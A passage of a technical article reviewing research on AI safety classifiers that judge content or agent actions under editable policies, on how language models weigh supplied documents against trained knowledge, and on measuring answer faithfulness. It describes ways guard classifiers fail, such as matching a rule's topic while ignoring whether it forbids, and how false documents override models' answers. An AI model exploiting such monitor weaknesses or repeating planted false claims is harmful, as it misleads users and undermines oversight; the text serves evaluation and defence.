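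Li and colleagues also cite the large standard deviations of the consistency rates as a sign of arbitrary verdicts, but these add no information because they follow from the rates. A yes-or-no outcome that occurs 79.6% of the time always has a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points.

### Tying the verdict to a numbered rule

As a remedy, Li and colleagues built their own classifier, LPG-4B, which must output either "safe" or a verdict that names the violated rule, such as "unsafe, policy 3". They trained it on about 40,000 examples, each with a newly drawn list of rules in random order, so that it couldn't rely on a rule's usual position. For each example, a larger model analyzed the user's intent and the relevant rules in writing, and LPG-4B was trained to compress that analysis into ten internal vectors instead of writing it out. As a result, it takes about 0.7 seconds per case,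 compared with 8.4 for Qwen3-4B with reasoning.

LPG reached 96.9% accuracy on GuardSet-X, compared with 81.7% for DynaGuard-8B, but LPG had trained on other examples from that dataset. The two models were nearly tied, at 72.2% and 71.8%, on a version of DynaBench with shuffled rules and some violated rules removed. That version also contains ordinary cases, so LPG's score doesn't measure its flip rate.

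Sadhu and colleagues measured the flip rate on 182 cases that LPG had flagged. When they removed the violated rule, the verdict changed in 44.5% of the cases. They then added a version of the rule that allowed what the original had forbidden, and the verdict changed in only 13 cases (7.1%).

The permissive rule covers the same subject as the rule it replaced, so LPG may be matching content to a rule by subject and responding much less to whether the rule forbids or allows it. Its training may have encouraged this, because every harmful example came with the rule it broke. A model could do well by recognising harm first and then finding the number of the matching rule. A test that only removed the rule would have made LPG look much more responsive to the policy text than it is.

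### Opposite rules and opposite cases

Even opposite rules leave a shortcut. If one rule always forbids and the other always permits, a model can answer from the rule's tone and ignore the case. Sadhu and colleagues prevented this by crossing two rules with two cases. Here is a simple example of such a set:

| | Company keeps the data for 60 days | Company keeps the data for 400 days |
|---|---|---|
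| Rule: delete data within 90 days | Allowed | Violation |
| Rule: keep data for at least a year | Violation | Allowed |

Each rule and each case appears once with each verdict, so neither the rule nor the case alone predicts the answer. A model that ignores the rule gives the same verdict on a case under both rules, so it always gets one of them wrong and can never get all four right. Coin flips would get all four right 6.25% of the time.

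LPG got all four right in 1.0% of 200 such sets. A general-purpose model with 8 billion weights got all four right in none of the sets when it had to answer with a single token, but in about 74% of a sample of 40 sets when it could reason step by step. The sample is small, and the reasoning took far more computation, but the result shows that the task is possible for a small model.

Larger general-purpose models seem to use the policy more. Weng and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.6-sol, judge the same 200 records of AI agents' actions under both a strict and a lenient version of one safety policy. Between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Of all 516 changes, 515 were from "unsafe" under the strict policy to "safe" under the lenient one, as expected.

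That is strong evidence that the policy affected the verdicts, since random changes would go both ways. But the lenient version also used softer wording, such as "should avoid" in place of "must not", so the models may have responded to its general tone. A higher flip rate isn't necessarily better, because some actions are unsafe under both versions.

Weng and colleagues also added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee. These additions changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe". An operator can use a similar edit as a control, since it changes the prompt but none of the rules.

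### Swapping names and definitions

Social scientists have faced this problem for longer, because they publish their labels as data. They label news reports and political texts using codebooks, which define each category and explain how to treat difficult cases. A codebook is much like a moderation policy with many labels.

Halterman and Keith developed several of the tests now in use and tried them on open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. In one test, they added an arbitrary exception to the codebook, saying that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about supporting elephants to the documents. The model had to answer correctly with both additions, with either one alone, and with neither. Only the combination of both should rule out the label. The two models tested did poorly, and also did worse when the labels had meaningless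 or swapped names.

These models are old, but the elephant test is still easy to run. No model can have learned the exception in training, and the version that adds only the extra sentence shows whether that sentence itself distracts the model.

He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, applied similar tests to reports of what one political actor did to another. The codebook's distinctions are fine. Announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, carrying it out as a protest and ending it after negotiations as yielding. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 15 categories, across four open-weight models:

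| Guidance in the prompt | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.457 |
| Short definitions | 0.574 |
| Definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases | 0.633 |

The guidance clearly helped. But when He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in the most detailed version, 21.2% of the answers changed on a subset of 312 examples, or about 66 answers per model. Accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 62.5%, because the gains and losses almost cancelled out. A researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed these changes, even though the published data would differ for one event in five.

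He and colleagues then replaced the category names with neutral ones like "LABEL_1". The models still achieved an F1 score of 0.52 with the detailed codebook, compared with 0.15 with labelled examples but no definitions. The definitions therefore improved the models' classifications. When the researchers instead attached each definition to another category's name, the score fell to 0.08.

The models probably used the definitions more than this last result suggests. The instructions still included the original names in places, with hints such as "convict and arrest" = COERCE, so the prompt contradicted itself. He et al. acknowledge that the test can't separate the effect of this contradiction from the influence of familiar names.

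Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used Halterman and Keith's three datasets and recorded where the answers went after a swap. These are averages for Mistral-7B over ten different swaps:

| Dataset | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 66% |
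| Party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 67% |

In all three datasets, the model kept the original label more often than it followed the new definition. Many answers matched neither, partly because the model often makes mistakes even with the normal codebook. Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times larger, followed the new definitions in about a quarter of cases for the first two datasets and in none for the third.

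Further training on labelled examples made the models more accurate under the normal codebook, but after a swap it mostly made them more likely to keep the original label. Across two models and three datasets, agreement with the original label after a swap rose by 5 to 29 points, while agreement with the new definition rose reliably in only one of the six combinations, by 2 points. An operator who trains a classifier on past decisions should therefore repeat the policy tests afterwards.

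Examples in the prompt had an even clearer effect. Mishra and colleagues swapped all the definitions but left the old labels on the retrieved examples. Mistral-7B's F1 under the new definitions was about 0.02. When they relabelled the examples to match, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. A platform that edits a rule but leaves old decisions in the prompt may therefore keep getting classifications that follow the old policy.

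Retrieved examples can also raise accuracy independently of the policy. In two of the datasets, choosing the most common label among the retrieved examples achieved 74–93% of the accuracy gain from including them.

Swapping category names is an extreme test, because no platform would define "spam" as a threat of violence. Mishra and colleagues didn't test a more realistic edit, which would keep the names and move the boundary between the categories. Their results show which set of definitions an answer matches but, as they note, don't identify the cause inside the model.

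### The same image under opposite policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* introduces PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark that tests the same images under different policies. It has 2,000 test cases built from 265 images, all but three of which are acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. For example, a medical policy might permit nudity in an educational picture, while a policy for a family service forbids it.

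To get the correct answers, the developers had three models describe each image, noting for instance whether it contains a weapon or has a medical context. They settled disagreements by majority vote, and software then applied each policy's rules to the description. If the correct answer for an image differs between policies, the difference therefore comes from the rules.

The benchmark's Policy Shift Score uses pairs of cases with the same image, the same type of risk and opposite correct answers. A pair counts only if the model gets both right. The score is the share of such pairs, averaged over groups of cases with the same image and type of risk. The last column below is the square of each model's accuracy, which is roughly the score to expect if its errors were independent:

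| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Accuracy squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2% | 59.2% | 3.2% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 57.8% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 70.6% | 50.6% | 55% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 76.9% | 72.1% | 61% |

GuardReasoner has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but it almost never gets both cases in a pair right. F1 is misleading here because about half the cases are violations, so a model that blocks everything would score 67%. GuardReasoner's shift score is also far below the 27% expected if its errors were independent, which means it usually gives the same verdict under both policies.

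GPT-5.4's low score is almost exactly what independent errors would produce, so the model may be misreading images or rules in general, with no special tendency to repeat a verdict. People judged 89% of the cases correctly, which would give them a score of about 79% if their errors were also independent.

PolicyShiftGuard-7B did best because its developers trained it on such pairs. The training rewarded the right answer in each case and penalised the model unless it scored "block" clearly higher under the policy that forbids the image than under the one that permits it. Without this penalty, F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%. *SingGuard* uses a related method that edits the rules and recomputes the correct label for each training example.

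The 7-billion-weight model had a shift score of 70.4% on new policies and 73.8% on familiar types. A 3-billion-weight version scored 50.5% on new policies and 79.0% on familiar types. Much of the smaller model's ability with familiar types didn't carry over to new policies, so operators should run the test with policies that the classifier's developers are unlikely to have used.

Reasoning helped some models but made them much slower. It raised the shift score of the small Qwen3.5-4B from 4.4% to 17.8%, but also raised the time per image from 0.09 seconds to 20. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which was trained on opposite policies, answers in 0.16 seconds without writing out any reasoning, so such training can achieve much of what reasoning does, at least for short verdicts on images.

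### Whether the cited rule caused the verdict

A classifier can find the rule on the right subject without working out whether the content breaks it. In Sadhu and colleagues' tests, LPG cited the right rule in 91–95% of cases but changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases when that rule became permissive.

LPG also generates "unsafe" before the rule number, so the number may not reflect what led to the verdict, as with the models' quotations in the Bluesky experiment.

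*AdaGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that writes an analysis, then gives its verdict as a list of violated rules, or a special marker if there are none. This order is better than giving the verdict first because the analysis can influence the verdict, but it doesn't guarantee that the model used the rule's exact terms. *AdaGuard* includes a useful test case in which an AI agent attempts a forbidden operation and fails. The agent has broken a rule against attempting the operation but not a rule against completing it. A classifier that only matches a rule's topic would cite either rule.

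*ConsisGuard* (2026) separates two questions about a model's written explanation: whether it applies the policy correctly, and whether the verdict follows from it. If the answer to either is no, a reviewer knows where the error is. But an explanation can pass both checks without having influenced the verdict.

Editing the policy gives more direct evidence. The operator can run the classifier again in three separate tests, with the cited rule removed, with that rule replaced by a permissive version and, as a control, with only an uncited rule removed. If the first two edits change the verdict and the third doesn't, the verdict very probably depended on the cited rule. If the verdict stays the same but the classifier now cites a different rule, a person should check whether the content also breaks that rule.

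## What decides the answer when a document contradicts the model's training

A classifier can keep flagging a post after someone deletes the rule against it from the prompt, because it learned in training to associate such posts with harm. A similar problem arises with factual questions if, for example, a pharmacy's leaflet gives one daily limit for a drug and the model learned another. Researchers call this contradiction between the supplied context and the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, a knowledge conflict.

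The results of early experiments on knowledge conflicts seemed inconsistent. According to the summary in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time in one experiment and followed the document about 96% of the time in another. Most of the difference comes from how the researchers wrote the false documents and trained the models.

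### Two early experiments

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. In one passage about the US declaring war on Germany in 1917, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

The figure of 47% isn't in their paper, which reports a wide range. A model trained on one set of questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a model trained on another set up to 75%. They also used a memorisation ratio, which leaves out any third answer:

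memorisation ratio = trained answers / (trained answers + document's answers)

For one model, this ratio was 29.5% on questions from its own training set, but only 1.5% on questions whose answers had never appeared there. Much of the model's tendency to keep its learned answer when the document contradicted it therefore came from training on those answers.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting each false answer. When the prompt contained two such passages and none supporting the trained answer, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio was 3.7%, which is probably the source of the 96% figure. The other seven models' ratios ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%.

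When Xie and colleagues changed only a name in a passage, rather than using one written from scratch, the same models tended to keep their trained answers. One altered passage described London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument, so the rest of the text still pointed to the original answer, a clue that a passage written from scratch doesn't contain.

The models also kept their trained answer more often when one of the passages supported it. GPT-4's ratio was 8.9% with two passages against its trained answer, 65.4% with one for and one against, and 50.3% with one for and two against. The order of the passages strongly affected Llama 2 7B, whose ratio was 33% when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last.

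All of these models are long out of date, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

### One false sentence in three situations

In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata argued that earlier experiments had mixed up three situations. In one, the prompt contains only a document and a question. In another, the model has given its own answer before receiving the document. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use.

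To compare them, he gave five models 450 questions from PopQA, a public dataset that asks, for example, who directed a film. Each question came with a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. For the second situation, the model first answered the question without any document. The next message began "New source disagrees", gave the false sentence and repeated the question. For the third, he used 100 questions and told the models that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge. The last three columns show how often each model gave the false answer:

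| Model | Correct without a document | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When the instructions told the models to use only the document, they gave the false answer essentially every time.

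Claude's fall from 99.1% to 85.1% may be partly due to the second message's warning that the sources disagreed, and not only to Claude having committed to an answer. When a single message repeated Claude's earlier answer after the words "You said" and left out the warning, Claude still followed the false sentence 94.2% of the time.

The last column also leaves out replies that gave neither the false answer nor the model's original one. The paper's breakdown by popularity implies that Claude followed the false sentence on 5 of the 100 questions, kept its original answer on 61 and gave neither on 34. For Gemini, the counts were 6, 45 and 49. The instruction was good at stopping these models from using the document, but much less reliable at getting them to give their original answers. Those answers were also often wrong, as the column of scores without a document shows.

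The questions were mostly about films, books and other creative works, and each "document" was one blunt sentence. Some of the false answers were absurd, such as that US senator Rand Paul's father was an Assyrian king. The experiment also didn't compare coherent documents with incoherent ones, so the part of the explanation about coherence still rests on the older work.

### Why famous facts are harder to override

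A model has probably read about a famous film many more times than about an obscure one. Jeripity Venkata used monthly Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of this, and estimated how they affect the odds that a model follows the false sentence after giving its own answer. For Claude, the result was:

log(odds) = constant − 0.391 × log(page views + 1)

The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but the observed rates fit the natural logarithm. With that base, a tenfold rise in page views multiplies the odds that Claude follows the document by e^(−0.391 × 2.303), or about 0.41. If Claude has a 90% chance of following the document about an obscure film (odds of 9 to 1), the chance is about 79% for a film with ten times as many views (3.7 to 1) and about 60% for one with a hundred times as many.

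Most of the models usually followed a single false sentence, even on famous subjects. Claude did so on 95.3% of the least viewed third of the questions, 88.0% of the middle third and 71.7% of the most viewed third. Llama's rate fell from 84.6% to 53.8%, while Gemini's hardly changed.

Popularity may partly stand in for whether the model knew the right answer. In the single-message version of the test, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had originally answered incorrectly and 56.6% of those it had answered correctly. The estimates don't separate the effect of popularity from the effect of knowing the answer.

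How often a fact changes may matter more than how popular it is. Augenstein reports that documents were less likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time or are disputed than about facts that never change, and that this distinction was a stronger and more consistent predictor than popularity. This is inconvenient for operators, who supply documents largely to keep up with changing facts, such as a daily limit.

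Jeripity Venkata looked for the same effect by counting edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and found none. The two results are compatible because most of his questions have permanent answers, and an edit to a person's entry rarely concerns the fact being asked about.

### What a change of wording can do

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, September 2026) made a broader check by repeating a 2023 experiment by Yu and colleagues, this time on 31 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:".

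With this prompt, Qwen3-14B never gave the capital it had learned in training. It gave that capital 95% of the time when the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is" replaced the question. Differences of more than 65 percentage points between prompts occurred in every model family except the old GPT-2.

Few users would write the second version, and the models received raw text without the usual chat format, so the swing doesn't show how a chat assistant would behave. It does show that testing one prompt isn't enough to establish whether a model relies more on its memory or the document. Further training after pretraining also had inconsistent effects, making the Qwen3 models rely less on memory and one version of the Ministral models rely on it more.

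The best-supported generalisation is that a false claim is more convincing in a coherent passage than as a bare statement. Replacing the statement with a fluent paragraph made all 31 models choose the document's answer more often, by 1 to 57 points. Length alone doesn't explain this, because an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells made many models follow the false statement less, although it had a similar effect to the fluent paragraph on the larger Pythia models.

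Larger models also tend to keep their trained answers more often, as Longpre and colleagues had found. This is partly because they know more. Some small models couldn't name the author of a single book in the test even without a conflicting document, so they had no trained answer to keep.

The effect of familiarity appeared in only 17 of the 31 models, which kept the learned capital more often for frequently mentioned countries. It was absent in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly. Their measure of frequency may also be a poor match for the text these models were trained on.

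Augenstein's group compared artificial test sets with documents that a search had found for claims that needed checking. Direct contradictions were rare in the real documents, and models resisted those documents less than the artificial tests suggested. An operator will learn more from testing a model on real leaflets with a few altered figures than from testing it on false statements about Poland.

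### Measuring how far a document moves the answer

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. A document might raise the probability of a wrong dose from 1% to 40% without changing the most likely answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines two scores that use the probabilities of all possible answers.

The persuasion score measures how much a context c changes the answers a to a question q:

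ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

Suppose the chatbot is choosing between two limits. Without the leaflet, it gives 4,000 mg a probability of 0.2 and 3,000 mg a probability of 0.8. The leaflet raises the probability of 4,000 mg to 0.6. The score is then

0.6 × log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.38

A score of 0 means the document had no effect. The score doesn't indicate direction, so a document that makes the model more certain of its trained answer also scores above 0.

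The susceptibility score belongs to the question. It is the average persuasion score over many possible contexts, weighted by how probable each context is:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) × ψ(c, q)

This equals the mutual information between the context and the answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. (For this to hold exactly, p(a | q) must be the average over those contexts, which the leaflet example simplifies.)

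Du and colleagues computed the scores for Pythia models on 122 kinds of fact, with both real and invented names. Contexts were more persuasive when they mentioned the subject of the question, and assertive wording ("Definitely, the capital is…") was more persuasive for yes-or-no questions. In the model they studied most closely, questions about well-known subjects had lower susceptibility scores. This agrees with the page-view results, although the Pythia models are much older.

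An operator with access to token probabilities could use the persuasion score to find leaflets that barely affect the answers. A low score may mean that the model isn't using the leaflet, or that its training already covered the leaflet's contents.

### What happens inside the model

In each layer of a language model, a feed-forward network follows attention and processes each position separately. Stored facts seem to come largely from the feed-forward networks in the early and middle layers. When the prompt mentions Poland, these networks add information associated with Poland at that position. Attention in later layers can then pick out the capital from that information.

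Attention can also carry the document's answer. It consists of many "heads" that run in parallel and can learn different functions, and some copy information from the context. According to Jeripity Venkata, earlier research traced unsupported answers to copying heads that fail to retain the document's content and to feed-forward networks that overwrite it with stored facts.

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, tested how attention and feed-forward networks interact in models that accept both text and images. When they blocked the tokens of a name, such as a building's, from attending to the false document, the models shifted strongly towards their trained answers. To check whether this happened simply because less of the document's information got through, they blocked attention again but restored the feed-forward outputs from a normal run. Most of the shift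 disappeared, so attention to the document seems to work largely by suppressing the feed-forward networks' recall of the stored fact.

The suppression often fails when the prompt shows a photograph instead of a name. When asked which country a building is in, Gemma 3 12B gave its trained answer 2% of the time if the prompt named the building and 83% of the time if it showed a picture. The model needs more layers to recognise the building in a picture, so the suppression comes too late. The gap was small or absent for some other facts, such as birth years, and for the larger Gemma 3 27B. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did little to close the gap. If customers can upload a photo of a medicine packet, the pharmacy should separately test questions that include photos.

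To find where the final answer becomes visible, Fouilhé and colleagues converted the model's intermediate numbers after each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The probabilities of the trained answer and the document's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network. However, Paraselli and colleagues could change the outcome by intervening much earlier, so the late layers alone don't determine it.

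Earlier work identified attention heads that mostly retrieve stored facts ("memory heads") and others that mostly retrieve information from the document ("context heads"). Removing one kind could shift a model's answers, which suggested that an engineer could make a model follow documents by switching off its memory heads. But switching off a fixed set of heads might work on one kind of prompt and fail on another. Fouilhé and colleagues describe research published in 2025 in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. The combined effect of intervening on several heads also wasn't always the sum of their separate effects.

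### Choosing which source should win

Whether the model should follow a document or its training depends on why the document is in the prompt. A policy defines the correct verdict, so it should override what the model learned about harm. A pharmacy's leaflet is only evidence, but it should usually override the training too, because it may be newer and a pharmacist can check it. An article that a customer pastes into the chat deserves less trust.

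A factual source should be judged by how often it is right when it disagrees with the model. Suppose that, in 100 such conflicts, a leaflet in the prompt is right 85 times, the model 10 times and neither 5 times. Always following the leaflet gives 85 correct answers. Choosing correctly between the two every time would give 95, so a more elaborate rule can gain at most ten answers, and a poor one would lose some.

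The model can also report the conflict and leave the decision to a person. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026), Luo, Rath and colleagues tested how often five recent models do this without being asked. They started with 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, they had a language model write a document supporting a wrong answer.

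In a multiple-choice test that also included two older datasets, the models chose the false document's answer most of the time on every dataset but one. Only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in their replies, so users who see only the reply would often miss the warning.

Luo and colleagues then put the documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, so they warned least often about the errors a reader would be most likely to miss. The models rated the documents' plausibility themselves, and experts might rate it differently.

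GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the error more often than the other models, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse. The researchers used no system prompt, so they didn't test whether an instruction to report contradictions would help. The pharmacy could try such an instruction. Quoting the leaflet and adding that the limit may have changed wouldn't break the chatbot's rule against stating other doses.

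### Instructions and training

The easiest way to make a model favour one source is to instruct it to. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, the instruction "Based ONLY on the following document" made every model use a false sentence. Telling a model to rely on its own knowledge worked far better for the three commercial models than for the two open-weight ones. That instruction is useful only if the model's knowledge is good, and the models in that test answered between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly from memory.

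Training can change the default. Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to a model's training data and trained it to give the answer in the passage. The memorisation ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. The model's accuracy on unaltered passages also rose by 4 to 7 points when the questions were unlike those in its training. But a model trained this way learns to follow the passage even when the passage is wrong.

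Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, tried to avoid that by training a system to weigh the two sources. It computes three scores:

- how closely the passage matches the question's subject
- how factually consistent the two are
- how likely the model is to answer correctly from memory

The system converts these scores into a few vectors that it adds to the start of the prompt, and the model learns during training to use them. Misleading passages overrode the model's knowledge 29.3 points less often than with ordinary prompting, and the model was 21.4 points better at using passages to fill gaps in its knowledge.

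It isn't clear what the consistency score measures in practice. Its formula compares the passage with the question, but a question like "What is the daily limit?" contains no fact for the passage to contradict. The score for the model's own knowledge may therefore strongly influence the answer when a passage is on the right subject but wrong.

### Changing the probabilities during generation

An operator who can read the model's token probabilities can also adjust them as it writes. Shi and colleagues introduced the best-known method, context-aware decoding, in 2024. It runs the model with and without the document c and combines the two results for a question x:

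p(y) ∝ p(y | c, x)^(1+a) / p(y | x)^a

The symbol ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1. With a = 0, this is ordinary generation. A larger a adds more weight to the tokens that the document made more probable.

In the leaflet example, 4,000 mg had a probability of 0.2 without the leaflet and 0.6 with it. With a = 0.5, the calculation for the two options is:

- 4,000 mg: 0.6^1.5 / 0.2^0.5 ≈ 1.04
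- 3,000 mg: 0.4^1.5 / 0.8^0.5 ≈ 0.28

After scaling, 4,000 mg has a probability of 1.04 / 1.32, or about 0.79. But in the pharmacy's case 4,000 mg is the outdated limit, so the method has made the unsafe answer more likely. The formula does not account for which limit is true, and would raise the probability of a correct leaflet's answer by the same amount.

It can also amplify the effect of an irrelevant passage. If the passage lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.7, the same setting lowers it further, to about 0.54.

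Later versions, including AdaCAD, COIECD and CoCoA, adjust the strength of the correction to the situation. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, change the comparison itself. They run the model once with the question and the documents, and once with the documents but no question:

p(y) ∝ p(y | c, x)^(1−η) × p(y | c)^η

The weight η changes from token to token. It rises when the two runs' predictions differ and when the search program has rated the passages as relevant. In one generated biography, η was 0.08 for the word "was" and 0.66 for the year of birth, so the method intervened mainly where the text stated a fact.

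Shihab and colleagues compared the methods using Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The accuracy column shows exact matches on Natural Questions, a standard set of search queries:

| Method | Answers supported by the passages | Accuracy | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 62.1% | 41.2% | 12.5 ms |
| Context-aware decoding | 65.4% | 42.1% | 24.1 ms |
| AdaCAD | 68.2% | 44.3% | 24.5 ms |
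| Grounded Decoding | 74.8% | 47.6% | 25.0 ms |

All three methods take about twice as long as ordinary generation because they run the model twice for every token. Support also improved more than accuracy. Grounded Decoding raised the share of supported answers by 12.7 points and accuracy by 6.4.

Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reproduce an incorrect document. Its check on the passages doesn't prevent this, because it uses the search program's relevance scores. An outdated leaflet for the right medicine would score just as well as the current one.

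The ranking in the table also may not hold elsewhere. Augenstein's group compared many techniques, from prompts to changes inside the model, and found that none was clearly best. Larger models used documents better on average, but a small model could beat them when used with the technique that suited it best. An operator should therefore compare the options on the system's own documents, including some with deliberate errors to see how often the model repeats the errors under each option.

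## Measuring whether an answer is supported by its documents

Comparing those options means measuring how much of each answer the documents support. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that a reader could check one at a time.
2. Compare each claim with the text the model received.
3. Label the claim "supported", "contradicted" or "absent", where "absent" means that the text doesn't settle it either way.
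4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total. The result is the answer's faithfulness.

Suppose the pharmacy's leaflet gives a limit of 4,000 mg a day and a minimum of four hours between doses. The chatbot replies that the customer can take up to 4,000 mg a day, that two hours between doses is enough, and that the tablets are suitable for vegans. The leaflet supports the first claim, contradicts the second and has no information about the third, so the reply scores 1/3.

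The second and third claims lower the score equally, but they have different causes. The model misread or overrode the leaflet on the gap between doses, an error that could hurt someone. The claim about vegans probably came from the model's weights and may well be true, so it makes sense to report contradictions separately.

The score also depends on whether it is averaged over answers or over claims. If the documents support all three claims in one answer and ten of the 20 claims in another, the average over answers is 75%, but only 57% of the 23 claims are supported. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) averages over answers so that long ones don't dominate the result.

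### Choosing and checking the judge

Checking every claim by hand is slow, so most operators use a language model, called the judge, to do it. The judge doesn't have to be large. Fischer and colleagues built Munin, an assistant that answers questions from a research group's own papers. They chose a judge with under a billion weights, which they could run on their own machines without sending unpublished work to another company.

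Fischer and colleagues first tested the judge on 120 responses from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people have marked the unsupported parts of model outputs. On question answering, it scored an AUROC of 0.950, where 0.5 is chance. On the dataset's other two tasks, summarising and describing structured data, it scored only 0.71 to 0.72. An operator should therefore validate a judge on the kind of answer it will be checking. They tested theirs on the right task but not the right subject, since RAGTruth isn't about science.

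Overall agreement with people can be misleading. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on an Android device without an internet connection. To choose a judge for its answers, Ren had five models decide whether medical answers met particular criteria, and compared 6,853 of their decisions with physicians' labels:

| Judge | Overall agreement | Agreement on met criteria | Agreement on unmet criteria |
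|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% |

Always answering "met" gives higher overall agreement than two of the real judges, because most answers met most criteria. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, which had the best balance between the last two columns.

The same model then failed Ren's validation for a different task, detecting unsupported claims, because it counted refusals and omissions as hallucinations. Ren replaced it with Lynx-70B, a specialised detector that flagged suspicious answers, and GPT-5, which sorted the flagged answers by type of error. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations. This removed many false alarms, since only 36–57% of Lynx's flags were correct.

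But GPT-5 did not initially check the answers that Lynx had passed. When Ren then had it check samples of 50 of them, the estimated error rate for one set of answers from Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, rose from 0.97% to 96.0%. Ren sets the higher figure aside because the answers were long and included sound medical detail that wasn't in the three supplied passages. By the definition above, though, that detail is still unsupported.

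The main problem with the 96% figure is that longer answers inflate it. It counts answers with at least one unsupported claim, and an answer with more claims is more likely to include one. The share of supported claims doesn't depend on length in this way, which is a good reason to report it instead.

Two steps that take less work can also help. One is to test an automatic checker on text whose accuracy is already known. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) did this with text built only from true statements, which scored 1.000, and with the same kind of text containing deliberate errors, which scored 0.593. The other is to give a judge examples of hallucinations that people have labelled. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that this made the judge's verdicts substantially better.

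### The judge needs everything the model read

A good judge still gives wrong results if it doesn't have the text that the model used. Fischer and colleagues had this problem when they compared Munin with a simpler system. Munin makes about seven tool calls per question, searching and reading until it has enough information to answer. The simpler system puts the five best matches in the prompt and answers once. In the first measurements, Munin's faithfulness was only 0.01 to 0.02 higher, a null result that held across two models and three runs.

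The cause was an incomplete log. The software that recorded the retrieved passages used a list of search tools that was older than two of Munin's retrieval stages, so the judge never received the passages from those stages and marked claims based on them as unsupported. With complete logs, the gap was large:

| Model | Five fixed matches | Munin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.282 | 0.540 | 0.258 |
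| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.290 | 0.627 | 0.336 |

Repeating the experiment didn't expose the fault because every run used the same faulty log. A simple safeguard is to copy a sentence from each retrieval stage's output and confirm that the judge labels it as supported.

The opposite mistake is to give the judge every document in the library. The judge may then find support for a claim in a document that the model never received.

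Even the corrected scores are probably too low, because the judge compares each claim with one passage at a time, so a claim that combines two passages gets no credit. But Munin read 26 to 38 passages per question, which gave the judge more chances to find support for something the model already knew. Scoring each system against its own passages doesn't remove this advantage, though Fischer and colleagues argue that it keeps the comparison from being inflated.

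### FACTS Grounding

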